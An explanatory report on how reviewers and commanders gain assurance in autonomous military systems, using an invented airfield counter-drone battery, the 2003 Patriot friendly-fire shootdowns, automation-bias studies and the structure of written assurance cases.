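# Assurance evidence for the decisions of autonomous military systems

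## Who has to be convinced, and of what

An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, chooses and carries out some actions without further human input. Military versions work on land, in water, in the air and in space, and some carry weapons. Before a force uses one, two groups must judge whether they can rely on its decisions. Reviewers examine the evidence about a type of system and approve, restrict or refuse it. Commanders decide whether, where and under what limits to use it in an operation. Both need assurance, which means justified confidence that the system will behave as claimed in stated conditions.

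The word "justified" is important in that definition. In AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, says that humans must have confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". A good demonstration or a supplier's reputation can produce that confidence, but assurance requires evidence and reasons to think the evidence is enough.

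### A counter-drone battery at an airfield

This example and its figures are invented. A military airfield has a battery of small interceptor missiles for shooting down drones. Radar and cameras follow everything that flies nearby, and software turns their readings into air tracks, each the path of one moving object. The software makes four kinds of decision. It classifies each track as a hostile drone, a friendly drone, a crewed aircraft, a bird or unknown. It prioritises the hostile tracks, so that a drone heading for the fuel store ranks above one circling the fence. It recommends a response to an operator at a console. It may also engage, or fire without waiting for the operator, but only at hostile drones and only within an area and time window set by the airfield's commander. Tonight that is three kilometres around the runway, from 22:00 to 04:00. The operator can stop any engagement.

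American policy classifies weapons mainly by whether an operator selects the targets they engage. The Department of Defense's governing directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, even when software finds, identifies and ranks those targets and times the shot.

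The line between systems that recommend and systems that act matters a good deal for approval but less for evidence. If the software labels a rescue helicopter as a hostile drone, an operator with six seconds to decide may well approve the shot, so a battery that only recommends still needs evidence about how well it classifies. The line may also shift. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes a future in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human stays in the loop for critical decisions.

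### Why the evidence differs from that for a conventional weapon

Engineers write the decision logic of a conventional weapon by hand, but much of the battery's logic comes from training data. According to *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a Department of Defense manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, models trained this way commonly depend on operating conditions strongly and in ways that are hard to anticipate, and repeated training on the same inputs can produce different models. Nobody can work out from the code what the software will do with a kite, a paraglider or a drone disguised as a gull, and nobody can list in advance everything that might fly past an airfield.

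*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, explains that people value an autonomous system because it can respond to situations that nobody programmed or foresaw, and that this same ability makes its behaviour hard to predict. It also makes the usual way of building up evidence harder to apply. With a traditional system, engineers break a clear requirement into precise smaller ones, test those, and use the results to argue that the whole system meets the original requirement. "Stop hostile drones" is harder to break down, because its meaning depends partly on the labels on the training images, which shape what the software will treat as hostile. Individual test results remain useful, but they support a conclusion about the whole system less well than they do for a traditional system.

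Older weapons meet surprises too, and a homing missile can lock on to the wrong ship, but its users have much more control over what it will encounter than a commander has over what an airfield's battery will encounter. The Department of Defense directive describes munitions that lock on after launch as relying on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the operator's chosen targets are within the seeker's reach when it switches on. An airfield commander can do a little of this, for instance by grounding friendly drones for the night, but can't control birds or the enemy.

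A human at the controls would normally handle some unexpected situations. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats the lack of continuous operator control as a key challenge of testing, and lists unknown performance in untested scenarios among the consequences. It also describes responsibility for safety as moving from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Evidence gathered before use has to provide assurance that once came from a trained operator's skill.

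For some newer systems, the methods do not exist. The 2024 Department of Defense manual excludes reinforcement learning (training by reward) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Yet NDTV quotes the department's chief AI officer announcing a network of AI agents to support commanders' targeting decisions.

### The terms, applied to the battery

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, analyses assurance as justified belief in four claims. The battery's version might run like this:

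1. The requirements match what the force wants. (Stopping drones before they reach the parked aircraft is what the airfield needs.)
2. The assumptions describe the world correctly. (Hostile drones fly no faster than 150 kilometres per hour, and every friendly aircraft carries a working transponder, a radio device that identifies it.)
3. The specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions. (Classifying a track within four seconds leaves time to intercept it.)
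4. The implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions. (The software does classify within four seconds.)

Verification checks the specification and the implementation to establish whether the engineers built the system correctly. For example, they can verify that the software meets the four-second limit by timing it and finding that it needs three seconds. Validation checks the requirements and the assumptions to establish whether this was the right system to build. If a new enemy drone flies at twice the assumed speed, the battery could lose the aircraft it protects even if it passes every timing check.

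Part of the claim about assumptions depends on where and when the system is used. The assumption that every friendly aircraft carries a transponder may hold at the test range but not at an airfield that shares its airspace with a gliding club. A reviewer in the capital can check whether the designers wrote the assumption down, but only people at the airfield can find out whether it is true on a given night.

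Most of the data behind these claims comes from test and evaluation, which means gathering data on a system's behaviour under stated conditions and judging it against stated criteria. Dstl defines a test as a check of one function that ends in pass or fail, and an evaluation as an overall judgement based on many tests and some experimental use. For example, testers might fly a quadcopter towards the battery at dusk to see whether the software classifies it in time. Evaluators would then use the results of several hundred such flights and a week's trial with an ordinary crew to judge whether the battery can protect an airfield.

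The operating envelope is the set of conditions (place, time, target, weather and opposition) for which the evidence supports use. If testers flew only small quadcopters by day in dry air, the envelope does not include a winged drone in fog. A use that is legitimate in one setting may also not be legitimate in another. According to the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander*, some counter-drone options appropriate for the battlefield are poorly suited to the American homeland, where the task force wants methods that cause little collateral damage.

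The test record fixes the envelope, which is easy to confuse with the limits the commander chooses (the three kilometres and the six hours). The software might not stop a commander from setting a window that is entirely within the battery's permissions but entirely outside the evidence from its tests.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards, and a named person must accept or refuse it. Rushby defines risk as the severity of harm multiplied by its frequency, and Dstl adds exposure, which grows with the number of systems and the time they run. Suppose that after every safeguard the battery still fires at a crewed aircraft once in 10,000 nights. A commander deciding whether to use it tonight faces a one in 10,000 chance of that happening. A reviewer approving the battery for 100 airfields should expect it about once every 100 nights. The two could reasonably reach opposite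 decisions.

Defence still relies largely on judgement to decide how much residual risk is acceptable. For civil aviation, Rushby cites US guidance that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour, a figure intended as an aid to engineering judgement. The Department of Defense directive gives no such figure. It requires developers to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements (force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target) to "acceptable levels", and it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing the setting of thresholds. It adds that this requirement does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging.

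Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, noticed that the directive used to require testing and training to "ensure" proper functioning and now requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" in it. He called the new requirement softer. It is, but it is probably also more realistic, since no amount of testing could guarantee how the battery will treat an object that nobody has yet flown near it. The drawback is that somebody now has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

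### Two judgements about one system

The reviewer decides whether a type of system is acceptable for a class of uses. In the United States, three senior officials make that judgement for most autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding, the release of the system to units for operational use. The battery would probably not need their approval, because the Department of Defense directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that they select and engage only objects, not people. The ordinary safety, legal and acquisition reviewers would decide instead. These rules may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026, reported by AP, requires an updated directive.

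A commander needs to know whether this battery is adequate for this airfield tonight. Under the directive, commanders must use a system consistently with its design, testing, operator training and approval, so they need to know what the testing covered. Meanwhile, the Department of War (the Department of Defense's second name since September 2025) has given them more freedom to act. Its policy on counter-unmanned aircraft systems (C-UAS), *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, gives commanders on the ground discretion to defend their airspace against all kinds of drone threats. Human judgement enters mainly through such choices. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that American policy requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, but does not require manual control of it.

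| | Reviewer | Commander |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Test reports, design documents and legal advice, but not the night on which a crew will use the system | The ground, the weather, friendly traffic and the likely enemy, but the test data only in summary |
| Decides | Whether to approve, restrict or refuse a type of system for a class of uses | Whether to switch this one on, over what area and for how long |
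| Can be blamed for | Approving on weak evidence, or withholding a system that would have saved lives | Using the system outside its limits, or leaving the airfield undefended |

Each can make two opposite mistakes, which Dstl describes as using a system too soon, while it is still unsafe, and using it too late, after missing valuable opportunities.

American policy now puts strong pressure on officials to approve counter-drone weapons without delay. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, summarises a memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells approval authorities to reuse relevant earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions, and to grant interim or conditional approvals where testing supports low or manageable risk. If an authority has not acted within 30 days, the requester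 notifies Hegseth's office. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that a November version requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force.

There is a fair case for this policy. Drones do fly over American bases, and reviewers can keep asking for one more test without consequence to themselves. Repeating a safety review for an identical system in an identical use also teaches little. But the policy immediately records a reviewer's delay, whereas the harm from a hasty approval may appear only after an accident, perhaps at someone else's airfield. Much also depends on what counts as "comparable". A reviewer needs time to decide whether a desert test record supports use beside a coastal gliding club, because the answer depends on the system's operating envelope.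 According to the same release, the memorandum does not authorise compromises to public or service members' safety.

### From test range to investigation

The first evidence about the battery comes from its developer, who trains the software and runs the first tests. Government testers then take over. The Department of Defense manual requires them to use an independent test dataset that they do not share with developers, who could otherwise tune the software to the test. The dataset must include examples unlike anything in the training data.

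Testers condense thousands of recorded tracks into a report with conclusions, which they pass to reviewers. A developer may also supply an assurance case, a documented argument that links the evidence to a stated claim about use. Reviewers can question both documents, but they mostly have to trust that the data were selected fairly.

After approval, the evidence changes form again. Under the Department of Defense directive, operators and commanders learn a system's capabilities and limitations through training, doctrine and procedures. A finding such as "classification fell from 98 to 81 per cent in fog" may therefore reach the airfield as a line in a manual advising caution in poor visibility. The most detail can be lost at this handover, the last before the person who has to use the information.

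During the mission, evidence starts to flow in the other direction, through a decision record that others can later use to reconstruct what happened. The record stores the commander's area and time window, the sensor readings, the software's classifications and the operator's actions. If the battery shoots down a friendly aircraft, investigators start from that record and work back to check whether the commander stayed within the approved limits, whether those limits reflected the test results, and whether the tests included similar aircraft in similar conditions.

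Civil aviation has a complete process for learning from incidents and correcting their causes. Operators report incidents promptly, investigators examine them dispassionately, and the regulator can order corrections or ground a fleet, as Rushby notes it did with the Boeing 787 in January 2013 over battery problems. The Department of Defense directive provides for part of this process. It requires data collection and monitoring after operational testing, new tests when the system or its surroundings change, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly to correct unintended behaviour. It contains no procedure for investigating an engagement that went wrong, so any investigation depends on rules made elsewhere.

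The organisations at each end of a handover may also merge. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies one American task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. Combining the three could preserve much of the information now lost between the test report and the airfield. But the people judging whether the battery is ready would then belong to the organisation waiting to deploy it.

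## How people come to trust an autonomous system without a written case

The airfield's commander may trust the battery completely without ever opening a test report on it, because she has watched it shoot down a drone and a colleague at another base speaks well of it. This is informal confidence, a belief in a system's reliability that rests on demonstration, reputation or experience, with no written argument that others can check. Her belief may well be correct, but neither she nor anyone else can tell which conditions it applies to, for example whether it covers a foggy night with gliders nearby.

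### Where the confidence comes from

A demonstration proves that a system can do something at least once. Suppose the supplier invites officers to a range, where the battery shoots down four drones out of four. The officers can confirm the hits but not how many rehearsals failed the week before, and the supplier chose the drones, the route and the weather. If no friendly aircraft flew that day, the officers also learned nothing about whether the battery would fire on one, which is the error the commander should fear most. Outsiders could check more if the organisers published every attempt, including rehearsals, though that would make the event more like a test.

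The supplier knows more about the battery than anyone else, including its unfixed faults, but it also wants to sell. A buyer who hears "extensively tested" can't check the claim without the results. Government programmes can be just as optimistic about their own products. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, describes a test of new software for Patriot, the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. He found that attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent in the test. But the request to release the software to units contained what he calls the usual "all is well with the system" comments, and mostly ignored the problems with crew performance and training.

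A system's reputation spreads easily, but people tend to lose sight of the conditions in which it was earned. Patriot gained a strong reputation for stopping Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, although outsiders disputed its record. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* mentions an influential study, co-written by MIT physicist Theodore Postol, that criticised Patriot's performance in that war. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, when Patriot was running in its automatic mode. Because no aircraft was lost, the close calls did not damage Patriot's reputation, and the Army went from self-congratulation to complacency. Units can earn reputations on equally narrow grounds. The Army judged Patriot crews largely on routine drills, and crews and commanders mistook skill at drills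 for readiness to fight.

Operators learn things from using a system that no report contains, such as that the battery's cameras struggle when the sun sets behind the hangars. But they may never see a rare failure. Over six months, a crew would very probably see no shot at a crewed aircraft whether the true rate was one in 10,000 nights or one in 2,000. Operators also tend to miss errors that have no consequences, such as the software briefly labeling a gull hostile. A reviewer can ask operators for their opinions, and Patriot's testers relied heavily on questionnaires, but Hawley warns that people new to a system's functions often "don't know what they don't know". Operators also take their experience with them when they leave, and as of 2017 Hawley thought the Army moved Patriot operators on before they became truly proficient.

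An operator's confidence can also mislead her. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment in which participants looked for undersea threats with and without automatic cues. As they tired, they grew more confident in their false alarms. The cues did not improve detection while participants were alert, but detection with the cues held up as they tired.

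Combat results come from the most relevant conditions, because the enemy chooses many of them. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted eight of these engagements as successes, because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. Other people can check a result like that. Still, the missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had. The count also leaves out how the system treated everything else in the sky, and Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft during the same invasion.

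### Trusting a system the right amount

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable a system is in the situation at hand. The battery classifies correctly 98 per cent of the time on a clear night, but only 81 per cent in fog. An operator who accepts every label will do well on the clear night and make many mistakes in fog. If she rechecks every label, she will lose seconds on the clear night that she may not be able to spare. To adjust, she needs to know both figures, or to have worked in both conditions and found out afterwards which labels were wrong. General praise for the battery doesn't help her because it doesn't distinguish between the two conditions.

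Automation bias is over-reliance on an automated system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms of it: failing to act because the system raised no alert, and acting on its incorrect advice. Under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting output that should be accepted, and it can also cause deaths. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected that output and shot the aircraft down.

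People can rely on a system without fully trusting it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats trust as a state of mind and over-reliance as behaviour, and notes that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A tired operator, for example, may go along with a system despite doubting it. Organisations can encourage over-reliance by treating a system as authoritative, which suggests to users that they needn't check it. A good record can also encourage over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

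Few experiments have tested any of this on military people. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, reviewed 45 papers relevant to autonomous weapons and listed both over-trust and under-trust among the challenges, but more than half of those papers are position papers. The best direct evidence comes from Kahn and colleagues, who tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from an earlier study, in which Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

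Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. Participants completed five practice rounds and then ten scored ones, with seven or ten seconds for each scored round and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or as still in testing. They randomised whether the advice was right.

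The cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of the rounds with advice, and the civilians in 23 per cent. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as some evidence that cadets are better calibrated, but say they can't prove that military training is the reason. The two groups scored almost the same on a general measure of trust in AI (0.61 for cadets, 0.59 for civilians), but the cadets tended to reject the statement that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians tended to accept it.

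The raw gap should be read with caution because it counts every change of answer, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are nearly guessing have more reason to take advice. Finally, the cadets were answering a twelve-minute survey for a little course credit, which is quite different from the situation of an officer in a missile battery at night.

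In a smaller finding, both groups changed their answers most often when the advice came from an AI that the researchers had described as extensively tested, a claim that a supplier might make in a brochure. Participants saw no test results, and the researchers had randomised the advice, so its accuracy was unrelated to the description.

People sometimes rely too little on a machine. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with an AI, participants missed useful help on 3.9 per cent of opportunities and followed bad advice on 1.7 per cent. The paper cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance overall, though context made a large difference. The Patriot crews of 2003 worked in a context that strongly encouraged over-reliance.

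### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's radar tracks flying objects and its computers classify each one. Operators see the results as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explains. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. According to Hawley, Patriot works in a lower and much more cluttered part of the sky, where misidentification is considerably more likely.

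The Army had taught its crews to expect the software to be right. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, says they were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that some of the officers' skills at tracking the air picture had deteriorated because of twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. A series of operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that this information never reached crew training or procedures. The programme assumed that operators would make up for the errors, and nobody tested whether they could.

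In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. Patriot sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

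The British inquiry found that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could send the encrypted IFF query but had not loaded the codes for the simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider air picture. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry concluded that if the battery's crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. It put the time for the decision at about one minute, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds, perhaps because he measured a different part of the engagement. The less time operators have, the less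 they can do to check the system's classification before relying on it.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command found the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry accepted that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules themselves, the firing doctrine and the training among eight contributory factors. The British account is more useful for judging the next system, because a crew can shoot down a friendly aircraft while doing exactly what it was trained to do.

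After that night, commanders wanted targets checked again before any shot. Hawley says units kept Patriot in automatic mode but held the launchers on standby. On 2 April a battery reported an incoming missile, and the officer at the battalion's control centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the officer meant only to prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires, and the Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

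The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account, in which two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch. Hawley says instead that radar interference had created a false missile track, and that the Patriot missile, finding nothing there, locked on to the jet. According to Central Command's summary, the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. The two batteries' agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because they had the same kind of radar and software and could make the same mistake.

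The Defense Science Board's task force called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but named three shortfalls behind the attacks on friendly forces. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and crews were trained to trust it, which suited heavy missile attacks but not a month with 41,000 coalition sorties and nine enemy missiles. The task force wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which meant changing the software, displays and training.

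A written case would have had to state the assumption that friendly aircraft answer the IFF query, and anyone who had seen the exercise results could then have challenged it. The case would not have repaired the Tornado's IFF. It is also less certain that the Army would have acted on a challenge. The task force was puzzled that such a well-known weakness had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix.

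Confidence in Patriot then collapsed as abruptly as it had grown. After the second incident the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, and in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after that.

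### The case for experience over paper

Some current leaders of American autonomous weapons programmes trust experience more than written evidence. Project Agincourt, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up on 30 September 2026, is preparing a new Autonomous Warfare Command. In a letter of 19 October, reported by MeriTalk, its leaders Owen West and Max Strasiser write that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that commanders must be able to use them in combat. The department is to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in quantity and which to drop. The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* also quotes them as saying that "urgency does not excuse imprecision" and promising to work analytically with operational units.

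Patriot's history supports this position. The "all is well" release request and the crew evaluations that rewarded drills were both paperwork. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still happened in later tests of Patriot upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script, as they constantly will against an enemy. He also argues that crews have to build trust gradually, through hands-on experience of hard cases, until they know when the system needs closer watching. A document cannot replace that experience. According to the letter, commanders in the Pacific and in Europe may also need different mixes of systems, which a single approval in Washington might not reflect.

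The proposal is weaker on how anyone will record the results. A competition shows which of two systems did better, but both may be too ready to fire on friendly aircraft. Successful systems will attract more money, so companies and units will have a reason to report their wins and leave out their close calls. The National Law Review notes that a Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing, which would again make the user the judge. MeriTalk says the letter does not specify when operational testing will begin. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a further memo, dated 30 November, that sets deadlines for nominating a commander and for reaching initial operating capability (1 October 2027). None of the milestones it reports concerns how units should record failures.

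### Turning use into evidence

A written case can include combat results if somebody has recorded them properly. The first thing to record is exposure, meaning how often the system had a chance to fail. US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the 2003 campaign and two of them hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent that the Army considered unacceptable. Across 41,000 coalition sorties, the same two losses come to about one in 20,000. The first rate indicates how far to trust a Patriot launch, and the second how much danger a pilot faced on an average flight. A commander told only that Patriot's record against missiles was nine out of nine would not know either rate.

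Somebody also has to count the failures, including those that did no damage, under a definition written before the results come in. If the Army had counted the close calls of 1991 this way, it would have had a warning twelve years early. Each entry also needs to state the place, weather, traffic, software version and operating mode, because without them nobody can tell whether the record applies to the next mission.

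After six months, the crew of the airfield's battery might informally report "no incidents". The log might record 180 nights, 1,080 hours and 310 passes by crewed aircraft, including two in which the software labelled the aircraft hostile and the operator stopped the engagement. If both happened among the 20 passes in fog, the commander has good reason to keep the battery from firing on its own in fog, even though her crew's report was truthful. Judging how much such small numbers prove takes statistics, but the log at least lets her and a reviewer argue from the same facts.

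| | Informal confidence | Written assurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Checkability | Others can question the person who holds it, but usually can't re-examine what that person saw | Others can trace each claim to its evidence and dispute either, if they have access and the expertise |
| Speed | An afternoon for a demonstration, months for a crew's own experience | Slow to write and review, and someone must revise it when the system or its use changes |
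| Cost | Little at first, but possibly a great deal after a misjudgement | Test time, specialist staff and independent reviewers, mostly before the system enters use |
| Transfer to other people | Spreads quickly as reputation, usually without its conditions, while the detailed knowledge leaves with the crew | Keeps the conditions attached, though a commander may receive only a summary |
| Typical failure | People rely on the system in new conditions because it succeeded in easier or more familiar ones | A tidy argument rests on a false assumption, or nobody acts on the weakness it exposes |

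## How a written assurance case is built

A written assurance case has three parts. The claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. The evidence is a record of what somebody observed or measured. The argument is the set of reasons why the evidence is enough to accept the claim.

Suppose the battery's supplier gives a reviewer 3,000 recorded tracks, with the software's label for each. Without a claim these are merely data, as Bloomfield and Rushby note in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). One reader might think they support using the battery in fog and another only on clear nights, and nobody could say which had misread the record. Without evidence, the reviewer has only the supplier's word that the battery rarely mistakes a helicopter for a drone. Without an argument, she has a claim and test reports but must work out how the reports support the claim.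 She may never notice that the claim covers nights and the testers flew only by day.

### Where the method comes from

Early safety laws specified what people had to build. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of Hartley Colliery, where 204 miners suffocated in 1862 after a broken pump beam blocked the only shaft. Britain then required at least two outlets from every seam. Such rules work well against dangers that have already killed people but don't address new ones.

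Britain gradually moved the work to the companies that ran the plants. The nuclear industry began writing safety cases for its designs after the Windscale accident of 1957. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should control it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods open. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases only after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Within a decade its reportable accidents had fallen by more than 75 per cent, though the companies probably made many other changes after the disaster.

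Early cases were narratives without an explicit argument. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system, and the engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative. They began to require an argument linking the evidence to the safety goals. At first people wrote these arguments as long prose, which was hard to review. Rushby quotes three researchers who reported in 1995 that they had to annotate industrial cases to "pull out" the argument. People began using diagrams to solve this problem.

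### Two notations

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) comes from the University of York, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. Their elements correspond closely:

| What it means | GSN | CAE | Example for the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something that should be true of the system | Goal | Claim | The battery fires only inside the commander's area |
| Why the support is enough | Strategy | Argument | The code checks the boundary before every launch, and no other code can launch |
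| Something observed or measured | Solution | Evidence | A report on 40 flights along the edge of the area |
| A condition on which the step depends | Context, assumption or justification | Side-claim, or an assumption that the writers accept without support | The battery knows its own position to within ten metres |

According to Rushby, GSN and CAE differ mainly in emphasis. GSN users concentrate on structure, so a reader can often follow the main argument from the diagram alone. CAE users put more effort into explaining each step, and the explanations can be quite long. GSN also offers patterns, which are outlines of whole arguments, while CAE offers blocks for building single steps.

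Rushby complains that both notations leave the meaning of some elements undefined. This causes trouble when several teams write one case. Suppose the classification team counts a drone as hostile once it crosses the fence, while the boundary team counts any drone without a transponder as hostile. Their two halves of the diagram will fit together, but the conclusion won't follow because each half uses a different definition of "hostile".

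CAE has five kinds of block:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "The battery is acceptably safe" becomes "the battery fires at a crewed aircraft no more than once in 10,000 nights".
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as one subclaim for each hazard.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. A result for the battery at the test range becomes a result for the battery at the airfield.
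- Calculation works out one value from others, such as the total reaction time from the times to classify, decide and launch.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to a report or measurement.

Most blocks need a side-claim. The side-claim for the substitution above is that the range and the airfield don't differ in any way that affects the software. This may be much harder to establish than the test result itself.

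### A fragment of the battery's case

The fragment below uses invented figures and covers the battery when it fires without waiting for the operator. Its top claim is "At a flat airfield, at night, in visibility of at least two kilometres, against up to six drones flying no faster than 150 kilometres per hour, the battery stops hostile drones without unacceptable risk to people or friendly aircraft."

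The conditions in the first half are the operating envelope. "Unacceptable" needs a figure, so the team adds a concretion step that defines it as more than one shot at a crewed aircraft in 10,000 nights. A battery that never fired would meet that limit, so a full case also needs a branch about how many hostile drones get through. The fragment covers only the safety branch, which has five subclaims.

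| Subclaim | Evidence | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Classification: the software almost never labels a crewed aircraft as a hostile drone | Results on recorded tracks that the developers have not seen, flights by helicopters and light aircraft, a report on what the training data cover | Aircraft at the airfield resemble those in the tests |
| Boundary keeping: the battery fires only if its missile will meet the target inside the commander's area and time window | A mathematical proof about the boundary-checking code, 40 flights along the edge of the area | Satellite navigation gives the correct position and time |
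| Safe shutdown: within a second of a sensor failing or visibility dropping below two kilometres, the battery stops firing by itself and alerts the operator | Tests in which engineers disconnect sensors, readings from the visibility sensor in fog | The operator is at the console and can take over |
| Operator control: the operator can see which track the battery is about to engage and can stop the shot in time | Timed trials with ordinary crews at the end of a night shift | No hostile drone flies faster than 150 kilometres per hour |
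| Security: nobody outside the crew can alter the software, the area or the sensor readings | Attempted break-ins by a hired team, checks that the battery runs only approved software | The satellite signals are genuine |

Boundary keeping and security both depend on satellite navigation. If an enemy's false signal shifts the battery's calculated position by 500 metres, the code will enforce a boundary in the wrong place, even though the proof about the code is still valid. All five subclaims also assume that the tested software is the software at the airfield. The team should write each shared assumption once and link it to every subclaim that needs it. Anyone who later learns that the assumption is false can then see which subclaims have lost support.

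The decomposition has a side-claim that these five subclaims cover every way the battery could harm the wrong people. They don't yet, because a missile that destroys a hostile drone inside the area may drop fragments on a barracks. With only a list of test results, nobody would have thought to look for this gap. The team must either add a sixth subclaim about debris or show that the danger is negligible.

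### Arguing for a component that nobody designed by hand

Engineers can explain why the boundary code should work, because they wrote it to work that way, but they can't do the same for the classifier. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a case can only set out reasons for confidence that already exist in the design. They warn that it may be impossible to find such reasons for a machine learning system after it has been trained, because it lacks the structure that would supply them.

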